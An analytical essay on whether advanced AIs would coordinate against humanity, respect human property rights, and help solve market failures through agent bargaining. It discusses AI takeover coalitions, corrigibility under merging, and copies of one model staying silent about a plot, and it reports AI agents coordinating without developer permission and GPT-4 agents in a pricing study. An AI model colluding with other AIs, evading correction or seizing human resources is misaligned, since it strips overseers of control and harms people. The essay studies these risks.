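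The two AIs might both accept a coin toss that gave each a nearly 50% chance of getting what it wanted. But an AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would skip the toss and make paperclips, so they would need a successor that honoured the toss. Dai concluded that AIs might merge into something irrational under standard decision theory.

Different beliefs can also keep AIs from merging. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a safe and each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they disagree on what it is. Each values the contents at 3 and could instead use the resources needed for one attempt to gain 2 elsewhere. Separately, each would try its own guess, which it thinks is worth 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, making an attempt worth only 1.35. It would leave the safe alone, so neither AI would want to merge.

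These examples show that AIs would need a better method than adding their goals together, but not that they couldn't merge. Hanson objects more broadly that AIs are unlikely to be vastly better at coordinating than people, and that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. For example, employees who all wanted the same thing could still waste their company's money because they knew different things.

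AIs might also have no explicit goals to add up. An AI's goals may be spread throughout its network and hard to separate from everything else it has learned. Dai has replied that AIs with separable goals would then have an advantage, because they could merge and outcompete the rest. That assumes such AIs would be nearly as capable in other ways.

Merging would also create a problem for AI safety. Many researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. Dai argues that a corrigible AI probably couldn't merge with one that wasn't, because the combined AI would have to either accept human correction or refuse it. If merging made AIs much more competitive, corrigible AIs could fall behind. But if people could keep most AIs corrigible, an AI they couldn't control would have a harder time finding partners.

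### Why very capable agents might still fail to agree

Rational agents can fight even when a deal would be better for both. Suppose a war between two AIs would destroy a fifth of all resources. A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects to get 56% of today's resources by fighting. B thinks its own chance is 60%, so it expects 48%. Their demands add up to 104%, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

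AIs could compare evidence about who would win a conflict, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength. Showing each other their code might settle the question, though it could also reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit, or the worst deal each would accept.

A second obstacle is that the AIs could break their agreements. Suppose two AIs, A and B, both know that A has an 80% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the damage of war by holding a lottery that gives A an 80% chance of getting everything. But if A lost the lottery, it could attack anyway. B would then have only a 4% chance of keeping its resources, because it would have to win both the lottery and the war, so B would refuse to take part. A trustworthy joint successor would solve this problem, if the AIs could build one.

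AI systems may have some disadvantages in cooperating with each other. A program that breaks a contract might be able to copy itself elsewhere and disappear, which is harder for a person with a body and an address. Two AIs with very different designs could also find each other harder to predict than two people would.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AIs' ability to coordinate may improve gradually. People would then see power concentrating in groups of AIs and could respond before those groups became too strong. Barnett expects humans to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people, so the AIs would still need law and compromise. A legal system that AIs kept for themselves may or may not also protect human property.

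Gradual improvement in AI could give people time, but they would have to use it. AIs wouldn't need to merge, or even stop fighting each other, to defeat humanity. European powers fought each other for centuries while conquering much of the world, and sometimes agreed on who would get what.

When someone suggested that AIs would gang up on humans as humans had ganged up on horses, Hanson replied that horses are terrible at coordinating compared with humans. He added that horses didn't build us, and we didn't start out working for individual horses in a society that horses ran. AIs do start out working for people, which gives people a large early advantage. But people could lose it if they let AIs run most of the economy and couldn't control the AIs' goals.

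### Many copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of the same AI model. These copies may hardly need to negotiate, because each could predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. If they were all working towards the same goal, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would count them as parts of a single AI. People can't copy themselves, so they could never join such a group on equal terms.

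Identical copies of an AI can still have different goals. If training gave every copy the goal of filling the world with paperclips, the copies would have no reason to compete. But if it gave each copy the goal of completing its own task, they could be rivals, for example when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller.

Copies could also cooperate to protect people. If a model cared about its users, every copy would start with that concern. But a flaw in the model would also be in every copy, so people couldn't count on one copy to report what another was doing.

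### Why an AI might side with people

An AI whose goals differ from its rivals' could make a deal with people instead, but people may not be able to offer it enough. In the seizure example, A and B get 107 by attacking together, or 53.5 each if they split it equally. A and humanity can make only 52 together, so people couldn't match that share even if they gave A everything.

But the attack might fail, leaving A with nothing. Suppose people offer A 42 to expose the plan, which would leave people with their original 10. A does better by accepting if it thinks the attack has less than about a 79% chance of success. If the AIs could make 1,000 together instead of 100, A's half of the gains would be worth 503.5, and A would do better by accepting the same offer only if it put the chance of success below about 8%. People would therefore do best to make such offers early. An AI whose goals were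 easy to satisfy might accept later, because it would value 42 nearly as much as 503.5.

People might need only one AI to accept an offer to inform on the others. If twenty AIs were involved and each independently had a 5% chance of informing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Copies of the same model wouldn't be independent, and might all stay silent for the same reason.

Humans also have governments and courts that could keep paying an AI for decades. AIs planning a takeover would have to trust partners they knew were willing to lie and break the law. But people might break their promises, and they might eventually be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. An AI could also ally with people and abandon them once it no longer needed their help.

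The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico helped Hernán Cortés defeat the Aztec empire in 1521, and the Spanish rewarded them with some privileges and self-government. They did better than many of their neighbours but still came under Spanish rule. Siding with the stronger party can protect a group without giving it an equal place in the coalition.

### Do today's AIs prefer each other?

One experiment suggests that AIs might favour each other without intending to. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of texts about the same thing, one by a person and one by a model. The texts described 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human-written advert to a list of features, and a model wrote a new advert from the list. The models then chose which product to recommend. Research assistants made the same kinds of choices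 without knowing who had written what.

The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI-written text.

| | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People also liked GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, but less often than the models did, and they usually preferred the human-written adverts for products. This suggests that the models didn't prefer GPT-4's text simply because it was better. However, only 13 people took part, and only six judged each type of text.

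Some models also tended to choose whichever text came first. Llama 3.1 did so in 73% of its product choices. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, but this tendency could still make a model's preference for AI text look weaker than it was. If a model chose the first text regardless of content 80% of the time, and chose the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, it would choose AI text only 58% of the time overall.

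These models weren't forming an alliance. They had nothing to gain from their choices, and a person who used AI to write an advert would benefit from the same bias. Laurito and colleagues worry that people might have to pay for AI writing help to get fair treatment. If AI agents later ran their own businesses, they might gradually come to deal mostly with each other without deciding to exclude people.

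The preference might also be for a model's own style rather than for AI text in general. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines this possibility in recruitment, where applicants and employers may both use language models. A model that favoured only its own style would not necessarily favour a rival company's AI over a person. In the product experiment, however, models also tended to favour adverts written by other models, though their preference for those by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral was slight.

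There is more direct evidence that AIs can work together against their developers' wishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that large numbers of OpenAI's agents had coordinated with each other without permission. AIs evidently don't need to be superintelligent to do this. But these agents came from a single developer, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether superintelligences with conflicting goals could trust each other, or whether one would accept a better offer from people.

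## Would AIs respect human property to protect their own?

People with nothing to sell and no way to fight might still keep their property if AIs needed the same rules to protect property from each other. Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees abroad relies on this possibility. He writes on Overcoming Bias that if robots use the same law for humans as for themselves, humans' savings should buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world.

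Hanson doesn't explain why robots would keep one law for everyone when they could have one for themselves and another for humans. He does mention that a democracy admitting many immigrants might worry that they would vote to overturn its laws. AIs with votes would be a bigger worry, since anyone with enough computers could run more of them.

In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi gives a reason for AIs to keep a single property law for themselves and humans. He proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they would have a lot to lose if property stopped being safe. Assadi works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

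### The fear of being next

In Assadi's account, property is a convention that every owner depends on. If one group loses everything, the rest wonder whether they will be next. They work and invest less because someone might take the proceeds, and soon there is less for anyone to buy. This can happen even if the victims produced nothing. Salib and Goldstein's contract rights protect people only while AIs want to buy something from them, whereas Assadi thinks his argument protects people who live entirely on income from capital.

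Assadi's example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Seizing the property would give each of the other Americans about $3,000. Assadi thinks the main reason they leave Alaska alone is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. But this is only a thought experiment, and most Americans would presumably find the idea appalling even if they profited from it.

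Fear alone would be enough to protect human property if the AIs would lose more from a seizure than they took. Let *h* be the fraction of all property that humans own, and *d* the fraction of total value that a seizure would destroy by discouraging work and investment. The AIs own 1 − *h* of the original total before the seizure and 1 − *d* after it, so as a group they gain only if *d* < *h*. If humans own 30% of everything, the AIs gain unless the seizure destroys at least 30% of total value. If humans own 2%, a seizure that destroys 3% leaves the AIs worse off.

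Most reasons for AIs to leave humans a share get weaker as AIs pull ahead of humans, but the wish to protect their own property could become a stronger reason, because humans would have less to steal. But if humans owned only 2% of all wealth, robbing them might also frighten everyone else less, and an AI that expected to keep most of what was stolen might not care what the others lost.

### Could AIs rob only the idle?

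Daniel Filan raised a different objection when he interviewed Assadi for episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. Property rights are valuable because they encourage useful work, so AIs could protect everyone who produces something and rob everyone who doesn't. An AI with a job would be safe under that rule and would have no reason to defend humans.

Assadi argues that an AI with a job won't always have one. He imagines three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest. The As do useful work today, but they expect better AIs to make them obsolete. Like humans, they will then have savings and nothing to sell. A rule that lets workers rob the idle will then apply to them too.

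Suppose an AI has savings of 100 and would get 5 if human property were seized. It should oppose the seizure if the precedent would raise its own chance of losing everything in retirement by more than 5 percentage points. If retirement is so far off that the AI values those savings at only half as much today, the threshold is 10 points.

The chain works only if nobody knows where it ends. If everyone knew that the Cs were the best AIs possible, the Cs would never need protection in retirement and could rob the Bs. The Bs would expect to be robbed however they treated the As, so they would gain nothing by sparing the As, and the As would gain nothing by sparing us. Filan thinks progress could eventually reach such a limit. Assadi replies that the economy would keep changing even then, because the AIs best at making one year's fad may not be best at making the next.

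Assadi also thinks the strongest AIs might not rob humans because they fear a strike. If they did 60% of the work and weaker AIs did the rest, robbing humans could make the weaker AIs refuse to work for the same pay. Filan objects that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replies that small, cheap models may always suit simple, repetitive jobs, so the strongest AIs would have to replace the ones they destroyed. But if those models will always have work, they have little reason to fear a rule that allows robbing those who don't work, and so little reason to strike on humans' behalf.

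Upgrades raise a similar problem, because an AI that could keep improving itself might never become obsolete. Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks that would be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, but human brains didn't evolve to be. If he is right, AIs could stop fearing that they will become obsolete while humans remain so.

### How the rule could change

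Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes so dominant that it can do everything for itself, because taking human property would then scare off no one it needs. He gives a 5–10% chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Whether this happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress speeds up if the number is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Based on AI's record so far, Assadi thinks the number is about as likely as not to be above 1. But developers were also adding chips and data over that period, and neither could grow much during a sudden explosion. His estimate dates from the start of 2026, so it doesn't reflect most of that year's progress in AI.

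The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly, because they would no longer need property rules to keep the peace. Assadi doubts that merging or inspecting each other's minds would let them coordinate that well. If they were merely much better at it than us, he thinks we could be as safe from them as an ice cream seller on a beach is from Amazon. The seller may not understand Amazon's legal structures or software, but the company doesn't seize the ice cream. The comparison leaves out that Amazon would face punishment from a state it doesn't control, whereas AIs might control the state.

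A third possibility is that AIs switch to a rule that protects only AIs. Suppose an AI that robs humans gains 5 if the other AIs do the same, but loses 50 if they still treat it as a thief. An AI benefits from robbery only if it is at least 91% sure that the others will join in. This makes the existing rule hard to change, but an AI-only rule would be just as hard to change once most AIs had adopted it. A new law could move all the AIs to the AI-only rule at once, because each would know that the others had heard about it.

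Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into AIs and humans. He expects firms and alliances that mix the two, and rivalries between groups of AIs. He argues that the division would be most tempting if humans gave AIs no rights, because all AIs would then share a grievance. He cites slave revolts, including Haiti's, after which Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there in 1804.

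Filan worries that each of many AIs might have a 0.5% chance of trying to take something from humans, and that the first theft would make others more likely. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63%. Assadi hopes that other AIs would stop the thief to protect the system, as people do with ordinary criminals.

### Hens, mice and ants

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AIs would see taking our property as theft. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that you wouldn't call a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. Likewise, one AI could take our property without making other AIs fear for theirs. They think any AI would much prefer this to pretending that slow, stupid primates owned almost everything on Earth.

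Humans will start with property titles in the same registers that AIs use, so an AI that ignored human titles would be ignoring records it relied on itself. Hens are in a different position, because nobody ever thought they owned their eggs, and taking the eggs breaks no rule. But farmers who take eggs from their hens still respect each other's barns, which shows that a property rule can work well without covering everyone.

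The supplement also describes an imaginary city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running across a board marked with the options. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how the arrangement would end, but they are confident that humans would eventually hold nearly all the power.

People who depend on others to manage their property can lose it even under a working legal system, where they can complain and hire lawyers. In the 1920s, oil made the Osage of Oklahoma some of the richest people in the world per head. Congress required many of them to have guardians, often white neighbours, to look after their money. Many guardians stole from them, and some Osage were murdered over oil rights. These crimes gave other Oklahomans no reason to think their own property was in danger.

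Katja Grace (2023) argues that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them, in response to the common objection that AIs won't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or roughly $3 of sugar. Grace estimates that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. We could also offer them a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, and both sides would gain. We can't make these deals because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return, but AIs will be able to tell us.

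Grace concedes that ants can do things we can't, whereas AIs may eventually do everything we can. Being able to talk to AIs doesn't help much with trade if we have nothing to offer. It matters more for Assadi's argument, because someone who understands a rule can promise to follow it.

Filan thinks this still expects too much of AIs, and compares it to how humans treat pigs. Pigs don't want to die, and sparing them might set a good example for AIs that will one day be stronger than us. But he believes that even among people who work on AI risk, most aren't vegetarian. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anyone else's rights. He also says most people have never thought about how AIs might treat humans, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming.

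### Russia under War Communism

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins economies comes from Russia. From 1918 to 1921, under policies later called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and suppressed private trade. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, give output on the territory of the future Soviet Union as a percentage of its 1913 level:

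| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 45 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 49 |
| All output, per head | 77 | 47 | 41 | 37 |

Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation wasn't the only cause of the fall in output. But Markevich and Harrison (2011) point out in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* that output fell fastest before the heaviest fighting, and that it fell most in the sectors the state was nationalising. Small workshops, most of which the state had not yet taken, barely shrank in 1918. Large factories may have shrunk more partly because they had been making munitions and the war with Germany had ended.

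Peasants also cut the area they sowed between 1917 and 1919, by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12% even in provinces without any. The state was taking whatever grain they didn't need for themselves and giving them little or nothing for it, so they had no reason to grow more. Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the collapse, though they say no one has yet done a definitive study.

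These peasants were workers, however, and robbing the people who grow your food does damage even if it frightens nobody else. The humans in Assadi's scenario are more like Russia's landlords, whose estates the peasants took over and kept farming after the revolution. Within months, the state was seizing the peasants' grain. An AI considering robbing humans could take that as a warning, although the Bolsheviks had cities and an army to feed and would probably have taken the grain anyway.

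### The removal of the Cherokee

Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was an expensive mistake. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged Native American nations to farm more intensively, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. Many Cherokee did so. In the 1830s, Andrew Jackson's government abandoned this policy and began forcing them west. Assadi argues that other nations learned not to trust the United States, which made its later wars longer and costlier.

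The government budgeted $500,000 for the whole policy of Indian removal and spent about $75 million, according to *'Unworthy Republic' Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of a book by the historian Claudio Saunt. But the review also says that northern financiers profited, and Publishers Weekly's review of *Unworthy Republic* says that southern slave owners wanted the land for cotton. Both groups could gain even if the country as a whole lost, because taxpayers met most of the bill. A few AIs might push to seize human property for the same reason.

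The effect on trust is harder to establish. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models how settlers and Native Americans chose between fighting and bargaining over land. According to The American Conservative, it found that they fought more when fighting became easier and bargained more when negotiating became easier. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties only after the Mexican War of the 1840s left the country with a standing army, so that settlers no longer had to do their own fighting. That timing fits the explanation that fighting became easier better than it fits distrust caused by removal, though distrust may have taken years to spread west.

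Counting treaties also makes relations look more peaceful than they were, because a signed contract can still involve a good deal of expropriation. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military strength to push down the price it paid for Native American land.

The Cherokee lost their land despite having more legal protection than Assadi's argument might lead us to expect. They had treaties, farms and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. But Congress had already passed the Indian Removal Act, by a margin of five votes in the House. Saunt writes that states then turned "ordinary property and criminal law into instruments of oppression".

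Fear of being next didn't stop white Americans from investing, and many of them bought the land. They could tell by race who was at risk, and the Cherokee could not cross that line by farming, signing treaties or winning in court. This case is much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's hen than to Assadi's Alaska.

### Tasmania

Assadi accepts that total expropriation probably did benefit the British in Tasmania. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had lost many skills. He writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate.

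The historical record contradicts that last claim. In the early 1830s, after years of fighting, the colonial government's agent George Augustus Robinson negotiated with the surviving bands, who then went to Flinders Island. In 1846, Tasmanians there petitioned Queen Victoria, describing an agreement with Robinson and the governor and saying they had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they had negotiated a peace and that the colony failed to honour it. Most of the exiles died, largely from disease. Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in the state, many of them descended from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

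The Tasmanians could therefore talk, make a promise and keep it, which Grace's ants can't do. This didn't save them, because the settlers wanted grazing land and had little use for their labour. Taking the land didn't make the settlers' own titles less secure either. An AI that wanted land for data centres could be in much the same position as the settlers.

Assadi is right that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. According to Chinese histories, some Mongols wanted to turn northern China into pasture, but the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded their ruler to tax it instead. But these conquerors needed local rulers to keep order or farmers to pay tax, so these cases are little evidence of how conquerors would treat people they didn't need.

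A better reason for hope is that AIs are joining an economy that humans built, unlike colonists who arrived from overseas with their own law and a huge lead. Assadi expects AIs to gain their lead over humans slowly enough that they come to depend on that economy's property rules. The Cherokee also lived alongside settlers for generations, but the settlers never depended on Cherokee titles to protect their own.

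### Would there be any retired AIs?

Assadi's argument is most convincing if there are many AIs of different strengths, they enter the economy gradually, and each expects a better one to replace it. It also requires that humans be hard to single out, which looks like its weakest assumption. Banks already have to know who their customers are, and websites routinely test whether a visitor is human. Owning shares in the same companies as AIs would give humans some protection, since seizing a company's assets would hurt every shareholder. But a government could cancel the shares registered to humans and leave the rest alone.

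Retired AIs could be useful allies to humans. If thousands of obsolete AIs were already living on their savings, a law that took property from idle owners would threaten them as well as humans. Today, however, an obsolete AI model has no savings, and its developer eventually stops running it. An AI that expects the same has no retirement to protect. To gain these allies, humans would have to let AIs keep property after they stopped being useful, and start doing so while humans still made the rules.

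That could make AIs unprofitable to build. Assadi suggests that developers would train AIs to want to pay back the cost of their training. He says this would reward companies for solving alignment. Alternatively, the law could give the developer a share of the AI's wages. Filan replies that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could make it do anything else, so humans wouldn't need property rights to protect them. Assadi thinks early AIs will be easy to align but that their successors' values will drift, and he wants property rules in place before that happens.

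Even then, AIs might take much, but not all, of what humans own. Assadi thinks Jefferson's plan made economic sense, although he describes it as a partly forced sale that might have left Native Americans with a tenth of their land. AIs could do something similar through a special tax on human landowners, which might alarm other owners much less than outright seizure. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Those figures don't include outcomes in which humans survive but keep only a tenth of their land.

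## Can cooperation between humans and AIs correct market failures?

AIs could harm people without taking their property. For example, the cooling fans of a data centre can keep a town awake. Economists call this noise an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision. Some economists hope that AI will make externalities much easier to deal with, because software agents could negotiate for millions of people at once.

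### When markets waste nothing

The usual case for markets rests on the first welfare theorem. It shows that market outcomes are efficient if everything people care about has a price, buyers and sellers know what they are trading, and nobody is big enough to move prices. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one person without hurting another.

To prove this, suppose some other division of goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's share must cost more than she has, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as they now spend, because otherwise they could have bought it and used the leftover money to get something even better. The alternative would therefore cost more than everything in the economy is worth, so the economy can't provide it.

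Efficient outcomes can still be terrible. The cook who earned $1 an hour and needed $4.50 could be living in an efficient economy, because paying the cook more would leave someone else with less.

Real markets also break the theorem's conditions. There is no market for quiet, so the data centre's owner has no reason to consider the harm its noise does. People enjoy a public good such as clean air whether or not they pay for it, so each would rather let the others pay. A seller may know that a car is faulty when the buyer doesn't. If a town has only two petrol stations, their owners may be able to keep prices high.

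### Coase's bargain

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected by an externality could sometimes fix it themselves. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* describes banana plantations that harm local fishermen. If the fishermen pay the owners to grow fewer bananas, both groups can end up better off.

Suppose the noise from a data centre does $30 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $300,000 in total, and the owner could stop it for $200,000. Stopping it would produce a net gain of $100,000. If each resident paid the owner $25, the owner would receive $250,000 and make a profit of $50,000, and each resident would be $5 better off.

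But somebody has to find the 10,000 residents, agree on a price with them and collect the money. If that costs $15 per resident, the bargaining costs $150,000, more than the $100,000 gain, so the noise continues. If AI agents can do it for $1 per resident, it costs $10,000 and leaves $90,000 to share. The deal is worth making at any cost below $10 per resident.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower such transaction costs dramatically, because most of these costs come from the time people spend on a deal. An agent could negotiate with many sellers at once and start months before anyone needed an answer. Shahidi and colleagues leave out superintelligence, so their argument is about AIs that work for people.

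In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier (2025) imagines AI agents putting a price on almost every nuisance. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery truck's agent checks what the households on a street would charge to put up with the truck's fumes, then either pays them or chooses another route. If 40 households want 5 cents each and a detour costs $3, the agent pays $2 and the truck drives through. If one household has a child with asthma and wants $4, the truck takes the detour. A ban would have kept the truck off the street in both cases.

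Krier also thinks agents could help people who are now too scattered to organise. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price.

Making bargaining easier can also create externalities. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when AI makes it easy to apply for jobs, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. One answer is to charge for things that used to be free. Cloudflare, which manages web traffic, has introduced a way for websites to charge AI agents that collect their content.

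### How well today's agents bargain

In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for a group of employees, with a budget of $100 per employee. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The average deal was worth about $22, far too little to justify hiring a human negotiator.

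Shopifreaks reported in *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) that, among the 69 participants, people with more advanced models got better deals, and those who lost out didn't seem to notice. These were colleagues trading things they could live without. People who failed to notice a bad deal over land or wages could lose much more.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested AI agents in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as certain dishes at a restaurant with parking. An order that met the whole request was worth twice its average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. A customer who paid $9 for a meal worth $20 gained $11 if everything was right and lost $9 if anything was missing.

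When the researchers showed the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the leading models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business that sold the right items, because they could ask about other features.

Giving the agents more options left customers worse off. When the first search returned 100 results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as big an advantage as a good offer. Newer models may search better, but if quick offers keep winning, businesses will spend money on speed that they could have spent on better food.

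Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that such mistakes would affect everyone else if many agents made the same ones. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge what their customer would pay by $10. If their errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so the average error will typically be about 10 cents and market prices will hardly change. If the agents are copies of one model with the same bias, the average error is $10. Prices then stop reflecting what people want, which affects even people who do their own shopping.

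### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

In the data centre example, each resident would like the others to pay. One person's $25 makes almost no difference to whether the noise stops, and those who don't pay will enjoy the quiet anyway. If more than a third of the residents don't pay, the rest can't cover the owner's $200,000 even if they each pay the full $30 that quiet is worth to them. An agent working faithfully for one resident might well advise against paying.

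The residents could agree that nobody pays unless everybody signs. That would stop free riding, but any one of them could then refuse to sign without a special reward. The same problem arises if residents have a right to quiet and the data centre wants to buy permission to make noise. Suppose the noise does $300,000 of harm and the data centre would pay up to $400,000 for permission. If two residents each demand $60,000 on top of compensation for their harm, the total exceeds what the data centre would pay and the deal fails.

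Krier suggests a bargaining club to deal with hold-outs. Each member privately enters the lowest price they would accept, the software makes the buyer a single offer, and everyone receives the same amount if the buyer accepts. The member who sets the price has a reason to exaggerate, although Krier argues that no member would. If the common price has to satisfy everyone, one resident who asks for $100 raises the total from $300,000 to $1 million. If it only has to satisfy most of them, some residents will have to put up with the noise for less than they would accept.

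Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the price they name. At a rate of 1% a year, a resident who claimed quiet was worth $60,000 to them would owe $600 annually. This would discourage bluffing, but a resident who really did value quiet that much would owe the same $600.

Even two parties can fail to agree if each conceals what the deal is worth to it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if either side's private valuation could turn out to be the higher one, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money. For example, the residents, acting as one party, might value quiet at anything from nothing to $400,000, and it might cost the owner anything in the same range, with every amount equally likely. Under the best possible scheme, they would make a deal only if quiet were worth at least $100,000 more to the residents than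 it cost the owner. They would miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but lose only about 16% of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the less valuable ones.

Faster agents don't solve this bargaining problem, because each side still gains by misrepresenting its position. Delegating to an agent might make it worse. Hadfield and Koh note that people often want a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that it is easier to give an AI such preferences than to find a person who has them. If both sides instruct their agents to accept no less than 60% of the gains, the agents will never agree.

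Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, in *Coasean Keep-away*, likewise find that transaction costs can be high even when the parties are few and can easily talk to each other. With three or more parties, the core can also be empty, so bargaining may never settle. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) reports that Coase knew of such examples but that they didn't change his views.

Somebody must also enforce the agreement. Krier accepts that courts would still have to make the truck's owner pay. But a court can't punish an AI agent without knowing who is responsible for it. Hadfield and Koh suggest registering each agent to a person or company that answers for what it does, or letting agents hold assets that a court could seize. The first option is hard to apply when that person or company couldn't have foreseen the agent's behaviour, since the law seldom holds people liable in such cases.

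Enforcement is hardest against whoever controls the courts. Krier accepts that rulers therefore have a commitment problem, but hopes that public records and automated audits would make abuse harder to hide. A reader replied on the Cosmos Institute website that people with stronger agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the rules. If AIs ran the courts too, a public record of the abuse might not help people much.

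### Who pays for the quiet

Bargaining can stop the data centre's noise no matter who has the legal right to decide, but that right determines who pays. The table compares each outcome with a case where the data centre was silent at no cost.

| | Residents | Owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise continues | −$300,000 | $0 | −$300,000 |
| Owner has a right to make noise, and residents buy quiet for $250,000 | −$260,000 | +$50,000 | −$210,000 |
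| Residents have a right to quiet | $0 | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |

When residents buy quiet through their AI agents, they save $40,000 compared with putting up with the noise, but they are still $260,000 worse off than if nobody had built the data centre. If residents have a right to quiet, the owner stops the noise without bargaining, because permission to continue would cost at least $300,000.

The residents must also have enough money to pay the owner. If they could spare only $15 each, their combined offer of $150,000 would be too low, and the noise would continue even though it did more harm than stopping it would cost. Krier accepts that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need cash, and treats the starting distribution of rights as a question for democratic politics. Krier also proposes giving everyone a free agent, which would help people bargain but wouldn't give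 them more money or rights to trade.

Thompson suggests that humanity could pay a superintelligence that was indifferent to people to limit the harm it did. Suppose it gains 50 from an activity that costs people 80. Both sides would be better off if people paid it between 50 and 80 to stop. But if people have only 30 to offer, they can't pay it enough to stop. If it could seize that 30 at a cost of 5, the offer would be worth only 5 to it, because accepting would save it only the cost of seizing.

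As the AI became more productive, people could also become unable to pay it enough to stop. If the activity came to be worth 500 to the AI, an offer of 80 wouldn't persuade it to stop, and stopping would no longer be efficient. If people had an enforceable right to forbid the activity, the AI would have to pay them at least 80 for permission, which it could easily afford. Without that right, it could go ahead and pay nothing. The outcome is efficient either way, but people are left with a loss of 80 if they don't have the right.

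Paying for restraint could also encourage threats. An AI that had received 50 for not doing something harmful might start planning harmful projects it would otherwise have ignored, to be paid for dropping them. Thompson's idea makes most sense while an AI still wants something that people can withhold and people can tell a real side effect from an invented one.

### When AIs set the prices

If AIs can reach agreements more easily, sellers may use them to agree on high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents had no other way to communicate, and neither knew its competitor was an AI. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating.

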